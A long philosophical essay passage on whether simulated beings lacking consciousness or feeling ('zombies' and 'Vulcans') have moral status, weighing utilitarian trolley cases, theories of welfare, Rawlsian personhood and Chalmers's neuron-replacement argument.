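In the later paper, Chalmers is still sympathetic to the claim that moral status requires consciousness, but no longer thinks it obviously correct. If he had to choose, he would kill the chicken and spare the planet, partly because he might be wrong about zombies. Apart from that doubt, he suggests that a zombie can arguably be intelligent and rational and can act for reasons, and that these capacities may confer some moral status by themselves. Many people in environmental ethics believe that a tree matters a little in its own right, though it isn't conscious. If a tree can have partial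 moral status, presumably a zombie can too. Chalmers concludes that it would not be unreasonable to allow zombies partial moral status, or perhaps even full moral status. He is still somewhat attracted to the view that partial status requires some kind of consciousness and full status requires conscious thought.

The comparison with trees doesn't help a utilitarian much. A tree's withering counts in the utilitarian sum only if it makes the tree's life go worse for the tree, and most utilitarians would deny that it does. They can't dismiss the zombie as quickly, because it seems to have many of the things that make a human life go well.

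### What a zombie could lose

Take a zombie who has spent ten years restoring a boat with her brother. She wants to sail it to the island where they grew up, and somebody deletes her a week before the launch. (The boat and the island are in the simulation too.)

Hedonism implies, as it did for the unconscious mathematician, that she loses nothing by dying. She would also have lost nothing if somebody had burned her alive, even though she would have screamed. When *s* is zero, we may sacrifice any number of zombies to spare one human a headache, unless the sacrifice harms someone else.

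On a desire theory, whether anything is lost depends on what a desire is. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) describes two versions of the view that wanting something means having certain dispositions towards it. On one version, wanting to sail means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems that you are sailing. The zombie has no such disposition, so she doesn't want to sail. On the other version, it means being disposed to bring it about that you sail. Her ten years of sanding and varnishing suggest that she has this disposition, so her death leaves a strong desire unfulfilled.

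An objective list theory raises the same problem for each item on the list. The zombie has apparently learned how to build boats, and finishing one looks like an achievement. Friendship is harder to judge, because she and her brother have it if it consists of loyalty and time spent together, but not if it requires felt affection.

If these goods count at all, they may count for a lot. On a pure desire theory, a zombie with the same desires as a human has exactly as much to lose, so a utilitarian must save the five zombies over the one human. Mixed accounts of welfare can give the same result. Suppose the human's future contains 40 units of welfare, 16 from pleasure and 24 from satisfied desires, knowledge and other such goods. A matching zombie has no pleasure but keeps the other 24. Five zombies then stand to lose 120 units, three times as much as the human. The sum favours the human only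 if the goods a zombie can have make up less than a fifth of the value of a human life, and few people who believe in such goods would put them that low.

This mixed account also has a strange consequence in the one-to-one case. Suppose the human has chronic pain that outweighs his pleasures by 10 units, while his other goods are still worth 24. His future is then worth 14 units. The zombie has the same friends and projects but no pain, so its future is worth 24. On this account, we should save the zombie and let the human die. Someone could accept this, but it conflicts with the judgement Chalmers holds most firmly.

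Howells-Whitaker and Lazar summarise an argument by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini that generalises the case of the boat. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini combine leading theories of well-being with leading theories of what it is to have a mental state. The combinations imply that certain AI systems could have well-being without being conscious, so the two philosophers deny that well-being requires consciousness.

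The argument is useful for showing how much a defender of the requirement has to reject or amend, but it is less decisive as evidence about zombies. Philosophers mostly developed theories of well-being by thinking about people, who are conscious. A theory may therefore omit consciousness because nobody needed to mention it, just as a theory of healthy eating needn't say that the eater must be alive.

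### Can only a conscious being want or know something?

One way to keep *s* at zero is to deny that zombies have minds of the relevant kind. In *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, Shepherd discusses such an argument by Declan Smithies. Smithies holds that a mental state such as a belief must be able to play a part in rational thought. Roughly, a belief is rational if it would survive an ideal process of critical reflection. To reflect on a belief, you must be able to find it by introspection, and introspection requires consciousness. A zombie therefore has no beliefs and, if the same holds for desires, no desires.

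Shepherd replies that we could describe introspection by what it does, such as letting someone report and revise her own states, and that a zombie or a sophisticated AI system could have a capacity that does the same. He also points to evidence that people have unconscious beliefs and intentions, and that these support inferences and sensible adjustments in behavior.

The evidence about people is weaker than it looks because it shows only that a particular piece of reasoning can happen without consciousness in someone who is otherwise conscious. Smithies allows unconscious states to play a rational role if their relation to consciousness is part of what makes them the states they are. A human's unconscious beliefs might meet this condition when a zombie's could not.

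The argument has a further problem even if Smithies is right about the mind. If we agree not to call the zombie's state a desire, she still has a state that has kept her working on the boat for ten years, that shapes her plans and that her deletion frustrates. We can give that state another name and ask whether frustrating it is bad for her. If it isn't, that should be because the state lacks something morally important. The obvious candidate is consciousness, so a defender of the requirement might as well appeal to it directly.

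### Consciousness as what makes other goods count

Chalmers grants, for the sake of argument, that zombies have desires and perhaps knowledge, but he suggests that consciousness enables these things to be valuable. In his view, things are genuinely meaningful only to a conscious being, so only such a being can be better or worse off for having a friend or finishing a boat.

Let *P* be the value of someone's pleasures minus pains, and *G* the value that her satisfied desires, knowledge and friendships would have in a conscious life. On the mixed account, her welfare is *P* + *G*, so a zombie's welfare is *G*. On Chalmers's suggestion, her welfare is *P* + *cG*, where *c* is 1 if she is conscious and 0 if she isn't. A zombie's welfare is then zero, even though pleasure may be a small part of what makes a conscious life good. The suggestion therefore gives the common answer in the five-to-one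 case without assuming hedonism.

Chalmers rejects hedonism because of cases like that of a person whose partner is secretly unfaithful. If he is right about these cases, something besides experience contributes to a conscious person's welfare. His position is consistent because the same thing might contribute nothing in a life without experience.

If an operation painlessly turned you into a zombie, your projects would still succeed and your friends would never notice. Most people would probably consider this about as bad for them as dying, though a parent might prefer it because the children would still have someone to look after them. If *G* counted without consciousness, the operation would leave you with a large part of what makes your life worth living, but it doesn't seem to leave you with any of it.

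I think this is the best evidence for the suggestion, but it depends on how the future looks to someone who is conscious now. Our horror at becoming a certain kind of being doesn't reliably show whether such beings matter, since most people would also hate to become a chicken, and chickens may still matter.

A case involving ignorance is harder for Chalmers. A woman emigrates and hopes for the rest of her life that the school in her village will stay open. It does, but she never hears about it. On a standard desire theory, her life goes better because the school survived. Her zombie twin has the same hope, and it comes true in the same way. Neither experiences anything as a result, so it is puzzling that the school's survival should benefit one and not the other. Chalmers could say that the school means something to the woman whenever she thinks of it and never means anything to her twin.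 That may be true, but it mostly repeats the claim it was meant to explain.

Another option is to count only what a being consciously registers. Shepherd discusses the philosopher Jonathan Birch's suggestion that consciousness raises a being's moral status because events that promote or thwart its interests then show up in its experience. But the woman never registers the school's survival, so if only registered events affected welfare, its survival couldn't benefit her. The person with the unfaithful partner never registers the deception either, and Chalmers rejected hedonism because of such cases. Shepherd objects that zombies can also register what happens to their interests, though without experience, and that Birch needs to say why this isn't enough.

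Chalmers adds, as an optional claim, that consciousness acquaints us with parts of reality. In philosophy, acquaintance means direct contact, such as you have with your own headache, rather than knowledge through testimony or inference. He suggests that things can be valuable for us only if they are something to us, and that acquaintance makes this possible.

Shepherd thinks this is the best explanation available to someone who makes consciousness the requirement, but doubts that it covers enough of what we value. He cites a test under which you are acquainted with something only if you can't doubt that it exists and can rule out every sceptical scenario in which it doesn't. Under this test, you are acquainted with your headache but not with your friend's kindness, since you might be dreaming her. If we are acquainted with so little, then we relate to most of what we value in some other way,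 such as through ordinary knowledge, which Shepherd argues zombies can also have.

One could reply that acquaintance needn't extend to every valuable thing, as long as there is somebody for whom things can matter. The explanation then rests again on the bare claim that consciousness makes someone a subject. I find this claim plausible, and it fits Chalmers's concession that zombies might have a partial kind of welfare which isn't anything *to* them. But people who don't share the intuition have been given no independent reason to accept it, and a utilitarian who rejects hedonism can't be certain that *s* is zero.

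### The case for zombies that know and plan

Shepherd argues that beings without consciousness may deserve moral consideration. He starts with the philosopher Shelly Kagan's case of a scientist who has captured a small robot and is about to cut it open when its mother rushes up and begs the scientist to let it go. Kagan stipulates that the robots aren't sentient, but has no doubt that dissecting the child would be wrong. He thinks the robots matter because they have plans, ambitions and hopes for their own lives. Uriah Kriegel replies that rearranging a collection of metal plates doesn't harm it. He complains that Kagan's description of the mother as desperate, angry and emotional leads us to imagine feelings the robots don't have.

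Because the case divides philosophers so sharply, Shepherd looks for an explanation of their judgements. A zombie could know that a painting is beautiful or that a sacrifice is noble, and could plan its life around such knowledge. He finds it compelling that such a being deserves the chance to carry out its plans. Luke Roelofs objects that our sympathy for zombies rests on a mistake, because they claim to feel things they don't feel. Shepherd answers that we can imagine a zombie that truthfully tells us it feels nothing, and asks to live long enough to finish its work because it considers the work important.

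This answer deals with Roelofs's point about deception, and I think it also weakens Kriegel's complaint, since nobody has to describe the honest zombie in emotional language. But the request is less moving without the emotion. Some people will take it as a reason to let the zombie finish, and others will see it as the output of a machine.

Shepherd directs the argument at people who already think that a conscious being could matter without feeling pleasure or pain. If thought and purpose make such a being matter, he asks, why should they stop mattering without consciousness? A hedonist would reject that starting point. Shepherd also says that zombies might have moral status without being welfare subjects, and leaves open how much they would count compared with us. A utilitarian who counts only welfare could grant this and still assign zombies a value of zero. So the argument gives us a reason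 to doubt the utilitarian calculation, but it doesn't establish what value zombies should have in it.

François Kammerer, who wrote *Ethics Without Sentience*, goes further than Shepherd. According to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, he argues against the moral significance of consciousness in general, whereas Shepherd can still say that consciousness adds something to a life that already matters. If consciousness has no significance at all, a human and a zombie who are otherwise alike matter equally, and we should be indifferent in the one-to-one case. Chalmers rejects this answer more confidently than any other. It is hard to accept, because nearly everyone who has had surgery thinks it matters a great deal whether the anaesthetic works.

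### Persons without sentience

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar approach the question through political philosophy. John Rawls wanted a conception of the person that citizens could share despite deep disagreements about religion and metaphysics. On his view, someone counts as a full and equal member of society in questions of justice if she has two capacities, which he calls the moral powers. The first is a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand, apply and act on fair terms of cooperation. The second is the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of a worthwhile life.

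Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither capacity requires sentience, or experience of any kind. Understanding a principle of justice and judging whether a policy violates it are mental activities, and Rawls never says that a particular feeling must accompany them. Theories on which desire requires experience don't settle the matter, because reasonable citizens can reject them and Rawls's conception is supposed to avoid taking sides. A nonconscious AI system could therefore in principle be a person. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think any present system is one, or that the capacities will appear unless developers deliberately build them in. They also doubt that anything could be a person for just a moment, since both capacities concern how someone conducts a life over time.

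If they are right, a zombie with a human's full range of abilities would be a person, and we could not dismiss a planet of such zombies as a collection of things. The chicken would not be a person. Rawls thought we owe animals compassion, but not the justification that citizens owe one another.

The verdict on the five-to-one trolley case is less clear. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject giving artificial persons the same rights as humans, because such persons would differ from us in their identity over time and in what they need to continue existing. They tentatively prefer to recognise them as persons and work out afresh what they and humans would owe each other. They also discuss whether the result is a reason to abandon Rawls's conception.

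A utilitarian could accept every step about Rawls and still be unpersuaded. The two capacities determine who can take part in a fair system of cooperation, and it may well be unfair to exclude a zombie that keeps its side of the bargain, but it doesn't follow that its death is bad for it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would say this complaint misses the point, because they think that what persons owe each other shouldn't be reduced to promoting good feelings and reducing bad ones. But if we save the zombies in a trolley case, somebody will certainly lose a life with experiences in it. I doubt that a conception designed to take no position on experience can justify ignoring that loss.

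### Sparing zombies for the sake of humans

Even if *s* is zero, sacrificing a zombie can harm ordinary humans. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin mentions that violence against humanlike beings could create a more violent culture, that the victims might fight back, and that they might be useful to others. He is talking about conscious beings without feelings, but his co-interviewer Arden Koehler points out that the same reasons apply to zombies.

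The oldest concern is the effect on the agent's character. Kant denied that we have duties to animals, but thought that people who treat them cruelly may become worse at carrying out their duties to other people. *Simulated Killing*, a chapter of an ethics textbook, applies this reasoning to violent video games and reports that the evidence is mixed. Playing a killer may lead someone with a violent disposition to do harm, but may have no ill effects on someone with an ordinary disposition. The chapter also imagines a prison where virtual killing calms the inmates and stops their riots. A utilitarian would have to count that effect in favour of virtual killing. None of this applies straightforwardly to zombies, because a player who shoots a scripted character knows that it is a game. Killing a zombie that calls you by name and argues with you might be much worse for your character.

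Whether such effects are reason enough to forbid killing a zombie depends on what we gain by killing it. Suppose a man deletes a zombie to save himself an hour's work, and this makes him slightly more likely to kill a person later. If that person would have had 40 more good years, or 233,600 waking hours, then raising the chance of the killing by more than 1 in 233,600 causes an expected loss greater than the hour he saved. Nobody could measure an effect that small, so it would be reasonable to forbid killing zombies for convenience.

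Now suppose he deletes five zombies to save someone with 40 good years ahead. For the damage to his character to outweigh her life, it would have to cause at least one comparable death, on average. It is hard to believe that one rescue would turn him into a killer. His motive matters too, since surgeons cut people open every day without becoming cruel. By the same standard, a general policy of such rescues would do more harm than good only if it took more years of good life from ordinary humans than it saved them.

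Distress to onlookers is usually a weaker reason to spare simulated beings. Watching five lifelike beings die could be traumatic even for people who know that the victims feel nothing, but watching a human die is traumatic too, and the sacrifice prevents that. The operator can also often delete zombies out of sight. And because the distress depends on how the victims look and sound, it is as much a reason to spare a scripted character with a convincing scream as to spare a zombie.

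Human attachment can matter more, because people may love a zombie for decades. Suppose that each close friend loses the equivalent of half a good year to mourning. If each of the five zombies has ten human friends, those friends lose 25 years in total. The human on the other track would lose 40 years and her 20 friends would lose 10, for a total of 50. The two sides would be equal only if each zombie had 20 close human friends. A backup could reduce the friends' loss to almost nothing if they accepted a restored companion. Some would not, just as a widow might not want a perfect replica of her husband.

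Usefulness is the only indirect reason that could easily outweigh a life. If one of the zombies is a medical researcher who would go on to save a thousand patients, a utilitarian should save her and let the human die. A utilitarian should make the same choice for a laboratory freezer that held the only sample of a vaccine.

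## Does a conscious being that cannot feel pleasure or pain count?

A simulated person might be conscious without ever feeling anything good or bad. She could watch a harbour, notice the tide turning and decide to chart it, but she would not enjoy the work or mind if somebody tore up the chart. Chalmers calls such a being a philosophical Vulcan, after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. If only pleasure and pain count, a Vulcan counts no more than a zombie, and a utilitarian may sacrifice any number of Vulcans to save one ordinary human.

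This problem rarely arises with animals, because feeling seems to be among the most primitive kinds of consciousness in evolution, and Chalmers therefore expects nearly every conscious animal to feel pain. Conscious machines, however, might arrive before machines that can suffer. Chalmers thinks current AI systems are arguably closer to perception and thought than to feeling, because engineers have standard ways to build at least analogues of perception and thought but no agreed proposal for building feeling. One speculative proposal identifies feeling with the reward that some systems learn to maximise.

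A complete brain emulation, if it were conscious, would presumably feel what the original person felt. But its makers could leave out the circuits for pleasure and pain, perhaps out of kindness. Chalmers notes that anyone who thinks only feeling matters has a reason to build AI systems without it, since they can't suffer. If he is right about Vulcans, those builders could end up creating beings that matter about as much as we do and treating them as tools.

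### What a Vulcan lacks

Mr Spock is not an example of a conscious being that cannot feel pleasure or pain. He is half human, and even the other Vulcans in *Star Trek* presumably feel pain and have only learned to control their emotions. Chalmers knows of no human example either. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who is insensitive to pain, also has little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of pleasant experiences. People with anhedonia, a condition associated with major depression, feel much less pleasure than others but can still suffer.

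Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, warns that when we imagine a Vulcan, we can leave in some feelings without noticing. He borrows the case of an injured motorcyclist whose anaesthetic has removed all bodily sensation, but who is still pleased that he survived. A Vulcan in his place would know that he had survived but could not feel pleased about it, and could not feel relief, hope or longing either.

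As Chalmers describes them, Vulcans still have goals. They may work to advance science or help the people around them because they judge these things important, though they won't eat good food for enjoyment.

Chalmers argues that many everyday perceptions and thoughts seem neutral, and that standard scientific models of feeling include neutral states. Seeing the colour of a door is a plausible example. This is his reply to the possible objection that Vulcans cannot exist because every conscious state feels at least slightly good or bad. A lifetime of only neutral states is a further step from a neutral moment, but it involves no obvious contradiction.

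### Five Vulcans, or an hour's drive

In the Vulcan trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill either one ordinary human or five Vulcans. Chalmers thinks we should not kill the five Vulcans to save the human. In a more extreme case, you can save an hour's travel by killing a single Vulcan, and he thinks that would be "monstrous".

A hedonistic utilitarian has trouble agreeing. Suppose the extra hour of driving is mildly unpleasant, and the Vulcan's death would affect nobody else. Killing her would spare the driver that unpleasantness without depriving the Vulcan of any pleasure, so it would leave a better balance of pleasure over pain.

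A Vulcan's life would outweigh the drive if it were worth more than one waking hour, or 1/233,600 of a human life with 40 years left. The trolley problem requires much more, since the five Vulcans would outweigh the human on the other track only if each were worth more than a fifth of a human life. Chalmers goes further than either case requires and holds that killing a Vulcan is far worse than killing a chicken and roughly as bad as killing a human. He allows that feeling could decide a choice between one Vulcan and one human, depending on whether the human's future is likely to be full of joy or of suffering.

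He admits that his first judgement about Vulcans is something of a brute intuition. Smithies says he feels its force too, but denies that it is reliable evidence.

### People who feel very little

To support the intuition, Chalmers argues from humans with a very narrow range of feeling:

1. Imagine people whose experiences are only ever very slightly pleasant or unpleasant.
2. Either they matter about as much as other humans, or they matter only a fraction as much.
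3. If they matter about as much, then only a tiny amount of feeling separates them from Vulcans, and it is hard to see how this could make a huge moral difference.
4. If they matter only a fraction as much, then real people with a narrow emotional range presumably matter much less than people with a wide one. He finds this obviously false, and monstrous.

A hedonistic utilitarian will probably object to the fourth step. On her view, pleasures and pains count equally whoever has them, so people with a narrow range of feeling don't have a lower status. They may not have less to lose either, because she measures what someone has to lose by the balance of pleasure over pain, not the range. Someone who is mildly content all day has more to lose than someone whose great joys are exactly cancelled by great miseries.

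This reply helps less when the person with the wide range is also happy. Suppose one group of people feel everything at a hundredth of the usual strength, so 40 good years give each of them as much pleasure as 0.4 ordinary good years. A hedonistic utilitarian would have to let 99 of them die to save one ordinary person with 40 good years ahead. Saying that the 99 have equal status and simply have less to lose hardly makes this conclusion more comfortable.

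The third step is weaker. A small difference can matter a great deal when it is the difference between some and none, and Chalmers may need to say this himself, since he is attracted to the view that full moral status depends on conscious thought. In a series of humanlike beings that all behave alike, conscious thinking could get fainter from one to the next until the last has none. On that view, a tiny change between the last two removes full moral status. If that is acceptable, someone who thinks moral status depends on feeling can accept a similar jump.

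Such a defender could hold that someone must be able to feel pleasure or pain to count at all, but that once she can, her friendships and achievements count in full. People who feel very little would then matter about as much as anyone else, and Vulcans would not matter at all. Smithies leaves room for this view, since he thinks that welfare requires some capacity for pleasure or displeasure but points out that this doesn't commit anyone to hedonistic utilitarianism. The argument from narrow range is therefore a serious objection to the view that only pleasure counts, but a much weaker one to the view that nothing counts without it.

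### Could a Vulcan matter only as a rainforest does?

Smithies suspects that the trolley cases confuse moral status with moral significance, which a thing can also have through its effects on others. Destroying a rainforest or a valuable painting to shorten your journey to work would be monstrous, even though neither has any welfare. So the wrongness of killing a Vulcan to save an hour's travel doesn't prove that she matters for her own sake.

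Chalmers replies that, in his judgment, Vulcans matter about as much as humans and in much the same way. He adds that killing a Vulcan would still be almost as bad even if her death affected no other being with moral status.

The comparison with paintings explains the case of the drive better than it explains the trolley problem. Few people would let a human die to save five paintings, so anyone who would let a human die rather than kill five Vulcans must see something more in the Vulcans. Smithies offers another explanation, that we may be confusing humanlike Vulcans with the humans they resemble. Stipulating that a Vulcan feels nothing can't remove this worry, because we can accept the stipulation and still picture her as frightened when the trolley comes.

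### Excluding zombies without excluding Vulcans

The deeper disagreement is about why consciousness should matter. In *Reality+*, Chalmers suggested that consciousness is valuable in itself and is the source of all other value. This would seem to explain why every conscious being, unlike a zombie, has something to lose.

Smithies objects that a thing can be valuable without being good for anyone. He uses G. E. Moore's example of two worlds that nobody will ever see, one full of beauty and the other a heap of filth. The beautiful world seems better, but it isn't better for anybody. Consciousness might likewise be valuable without benefiting the being that has it. Smithies also considers a creature whose only experience is a mildly unpleasant pain. If being conscious were itself a benefit, it could outweigh a pain that was mild enough, and the creature would be better off than if it were unconscious,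 which Smithies finds implausible.

Smithies's own explanation begins with the resonance constraint, the idea that what is good for you must connect in some way with what you find attractive. He takes this to mean that nothing can have welfare unless it has desires or similar attitudes that give it reasons to act. He argues that such attitudes give a being reasons only by disposing it to feel pleasure in what it wants. He concludes that a being that can't feel pleasure or displeasure has no welfare.

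The second step relies on Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off, though he doesn't want to hear music or news and gets no pleasure from turning it on. Smithies thinks this man has no reason to turn on radios, and that doing so isn't good for him, because a mere drive is not a desire. If drives were enough to give Vulcans desires, they would give zombies desires too.

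Chalmers thinks the man does want to turn on radios and has at least some reason to, if not a good one. More importantly, a Vulcan scientist differs from him because she believes science is important, and that belief can justify her work. Chalmers also cites neuroscientists who distinguish wanting from liking and argue that each can occur without the other. Some of our own desires seem to rest on a judgement of value rather than on pleasure, and he thinks these are about as morally significant as our other desires.

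Smithies answers that beliefs about value can't supply the missing reason. An unjustified belief can't justify an action, and a justified one only passes on whatever justification it rests on. As Chalmers says, the same argument would cast doubt on beliefs about mathematics, where we normally accept that some beliefs need no further support or that beliefs can support one another. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, also finds Smithies's argument about beliefs unconvincing, although he agrees that welfare requires feeling.

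Chalmers seems to be right in this exchange, but his argument doesn't show that Vulcans have welfare. An exhausted doctor may feel nothing about her next patient and still have an excellent reason to treat him, because the treatment is good for him. That doesn't mean treating him is good for her. A Vulcan could likewise have good reasons for everything she does without being better off for doing it.

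Chalmers also relies on intuition when he treats desires without feeling as enough for moral status in a Vulcan but not in a zombie. Smithies would restore consistency by denying moral status to Vulcans as well. Shepherd's argument about beings that know and plan gives some reason to grant it to both.

### Roelofs's proposal

Luke Roelofs looks for a position between these two. Roelofs holds that a being has moral status if and only if it has conscious states that motivate it by giving it reasons to act. Pleasure and pain qualify, and a conscious judgement that something is worth doing may too. If it does, Vulcans have moral status, though zombies still lack it. Roelofs officially leaves open which kinds of consciousness can motivate in this way, while Smithies holds that only feeling can.

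Chalmers considers the proposal much more tenable than requiring feelings, but worries that it excludes too much. He imagines pure thinkers, who have rich conscious thoughts about mathematics or philosophy but no senses, no feelings and no motivation to act. He is inclined to say that killing one would be about as wrong as killing an ordinary human. A defender of Roelofs could reply that a pure thinker at least wants to think, which is a motivation. Chalmers grants this, and isn't sure there could be a thinker whose thoughts kept coming without any desire to think.

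### The blob on the sea floor

Smithies uses the Blob, an imaginary alien that can't move itself, to test the claim that all conscious beings count. The Blob has sensations and perceptions and can think that something is red, but it is indifferent to red things and to its own survival. Moving red objects closer wouldn't benefit it, and he argues that destroying it wouldn't harm it.

He compares this with his own case. If an accident were going to leave him permanently comatose, he would not prefer hearing a monotonous tune to experiencing nothing.

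In his reply, Chalmers describes a simpler blob that has occasional experiences of brightness "and nothing more". He is somewhat inclined to give it partial moral status, since any experience may bring some meaning or contact with the world, but he is open to being wrong. He also doubts the resonance constraint. He thinks consciousness can be good for a being that has no attitude towards it, and that a sufficiently rational blob would find its experience attractive anyway. If we have to exclude the simple blob, he would require feeling, conscious thought or conscious agency for moral status, a test Vulcans would pass.

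Smithies's Blob is a harder case because it thinks. Chalmers says that a blob that can consciously think seems to matter morally and perhaps has full moral status. But if conscious thought is sufficient for full status, a creature that drifts about thinking "that is red" has the same status as a human, which is very hard to believe. Chalmers concedes that full status may need further conditions, though the problem he has in mind is that some animals may have conscious thoughts.

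An obvious further condition is that the being has goals, which would bring his view close to Roelofs's. Our different reactions to the two cases suggest that we care about goals. People who want to spare the Vulcan scientist are probably thinking of her unfinished research, and the Blob has no projects of its own.

### What one Vulcan has to lose

For a utilitarian, whether Vulcans have moral status is a separate question from how much welfare they would lose by dying. A Vulcan might have full moral status and still have less to lose because her future contains no pleasure, just as a human might have less to lose because she has little time left.

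Mogensen argues that a being can have moral status without having any welfare. He describes Artemis, perhaps an alien or a robot, who reflects on her reasons, judges them competently and runs her own life free of manipulation. He argues that she needs no feelings to do this, and that we would owe her respect even if nothing could be good or bad for her. This gives non-utilitarians a way to condemn killing a Vulcan to save an hour's drive without claiming that the Vulcan has any welfare.

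Utilitarians can't use it, because they count only welfare. Van der Deijl-Kloeg (2025) links moral status more closely to welfare, arguing in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View* that sentience gives a being moral status because it gives the being a level of welfare, not merely a capacity for welfare.

The table compares one Vulcan with one ordinary human under the three accounts of welfare. In this comparison, both have 40 years left to live and similar projects, the human's life contains more pleasure than pain, and neither death affects anyone else.

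| Account of welfare | What the Vulcan loses by dying | Whom to save |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Nothing | The human |
| Desire theory, if any goal counts | Nearly as much as the human | Close to even |
| Desire theory, if only felt desires count | Nothing | The human |
| Objective list | Listed goods that need no feeling, such as knowledge | The human, by a margin that depends on the list |

The two versions of the desire theory give very different answers, and Mogensen thinks there are strong arguments for the version on which only felt desires count. One, which he takes from Heathwood, concerns things we do purely out of duty, without any positive feeling. Intuitively, a man who gives up his weekends to care for an uncle he dislikes is acting against his own interests. Yet if achieving any goal made us better off, he would benefit from succeeding. A Vulcan pursues all her goals without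 positive feeling, so this argument suggests that achieving them does not benefit her.

Another of Mogensen's examples is less convincing when applied to Vulcans. Stan, a lawyer who thrives in the big city, sincerely believes life in a small town would be best for him, but whenever he visits one he becomes glum and struggles to get out of bed. Mogensen concludes that Stan is mistaken about what is good for him. That seems right, but Stan's misery is itself bad for him. A Vulcan who moved to the same town would never be miserable, so the example doesn't show that she would gain nothing by getting what she wanted.

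Fewer goods may also be open to a Vulcan than it seems. Mogensen points out that loving relationships and the appreciation of beauty involve positive feelings, and that achievement may require a capacity for unpleasant ones, because it takes effort. Suppose that a human's future is worth 40 units and a Vulcan's is worth 6. Five Vulcans would then lose a total of 30 units, so a utilitarian would have to save the human, though seven Vulcans would outweigh her. Five are enough only if each has more than 8 units to lose, so Chalmers's verdict on the trolley problem depends on how many of the goods in a human life are possible without feeling.

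Harms short of death are easier to judge, because a Vulcan can't suffer on any of these accounts. Suppose the simulated people in the earlier hospital example were Vulcans and the disruption did no lasting damage. Each would lose at most ten hours of activity. If each of those hours counts as an ordinary waking hour, the procedure could disrupt 23,360 Vulcans before their losses equalled the patient's gain. That is ten times as many as when the procedure caused the milder pain.

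## What should be done when nobody knows whether simulated beings are conscious?

All the trolley problems so far stipulate what the simulated people are like. Someone who really had to choose between five simulated people and one ordinary human could not assume this. She could ask the five whether they were conscious, but zombies that behaved like humans would also say yes.

A utilitarian who doesn't know whether simulated beings are conscious has to estimate the probability that they are. Philosophers disagree widely about that probability, even for complete brain emulations, the simulated beings with the strongest case for consciousness.

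### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends the principle of organizational invariance, on which any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has experiences of exactly the same kind. A functional organisation is a pattern of cause and effect among a system's components, whatever they are made of. To specify one, you list the components, the states each can be in, and how each component's next state depends on the current states of all the components and on outside input.

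Some critics find the principle absurd because very odd things could have the right organisation. Ned Block's example is the population of China, and John Searle's is a set of water pipes. Chalmers replies that it is just as odd that a hundred billion neurons produce experience.

His own argument starts by supposing that the principle is false. There could then be a silicon duplicate of Chalmers, which he calls Robot, with the same organisation but no experience. Chalmers imagines replacing his neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal as the neurons did. Neighbouring chips communicate digitally, and the process continues until no neurons are left. The organisation stays the same at every stage, so the behaviour does too. The series begins with a conscious man who has a throbbing headache and is watching basketball players in bright red and yellow, and it ends with Robot,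 who cheers and complains in the same way but feels nothing.

The experience must have disappeared at some point as chips replaced the neurons. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron ended a rich field of experience, and someone could turn the experience on and off by switching back and forth between that neuron and its chip. Chalmers finds this very implausible, because no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump.

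If the experience faded instead, someone in the middle of the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would see a dull pink where the original man saw bright red, and would have only a twinge of headache. Joe would still rave about the red and complain about his throbbing head, because his organisation hasn't changed. He would be rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything he feels. Nobody has ever met a healthy person like that. Chalmers concludes that the experience probably neither vanishes nor fades, which would make Robot conscious. He doesn't claim to have proved this, because the idea of Joe contains no contradiction.

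*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents a simpler version of the argument as an objection to answer. In this version, replacing one neuron makes a negligible difference, so it leaves consciousness unchanged, and the same is true of every other neuron. This version is weak because negligible changes can add up, as when a man goes bald by losing one hair at a time. In his own version, Chalmers allows for the gradual loss of consciousness but objects to what it would imply about Joe.

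Some theorists accept that implication. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) discusses integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a quantity called Φ. In Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch's version, Φ gradually falls to a negligible level as digitally simulated neurons replace biological ones. The paper describes a hypothetical patient who believes this theory and then learns from a brain scan that simulated neurons are producing everything he says and does. His theory implies that he feels nothing, but he would presumably still insist that he does.

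### Milliseconds and oscillations

In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith denies that anyone could replace neurons with chips and keep everything else the same. Timing matters a great deal in a brain, so a chip that responds a millisecond late doesn't work exactly like the neuron it replaces. As more chips go in, the differences accumulate, and some will show up in how the person moves and speaks. We therefore have no reason to assume that experience stays the same, and it might change a little at first and then a lot.

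Godfrey-Smith, drawing on Bruno van Swinderen's research on fly brains, also suggests what the chips might leave out. Neurons send each other brief electrical pulses, or spikes, while rhythmic electrical oscillations occur across large parts of the brain. The oscillations make spikes more or less likely, and the spikes alter the oscillations. A neuron may fire as part of one group of cells and, a moment later, as part of another. Godfrey-Smith would bet that experience depends on both the spikes and the oscillations. If so, a computer that stores and updates numbers for the oscillations represents them but doesn't contain them, much as a computer model of a tide doesn't move any water.

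He admits he can't show that the material matters. His main claim is that the usual reasons for thinking it doesn't are poor.

Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, answers that the parts of a computer do affect one another, and that their pattern of activity can match the brain's oscillations at a certain level of abstraction. He thinks the real disagreement is about which level matters for consciousness. He adds that his argument doesn't require behaviour to stay exactly the same, as long as it stays humanlike and patients don't report that their experiences are fading.

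Chalmers seems right that a delay of milliseconds doesn't weaken his argument. If Joe speaks very slightly late and his experience of red has faded to pink, he is still wrong about nearly everything he feels, which is as hard to believe as before. Oscillations are a more serious problem. If chips that copy only neurons' spikes disrupt them, a patient may become confused or fall silent halfway through the replacement, and it would not be odd if his experience faded too. Chalmers suspects that neuron replacement will work and may even happen in the coming decades. If patients stayed coherent, Godfrey-Smith's objection would be much weaker.

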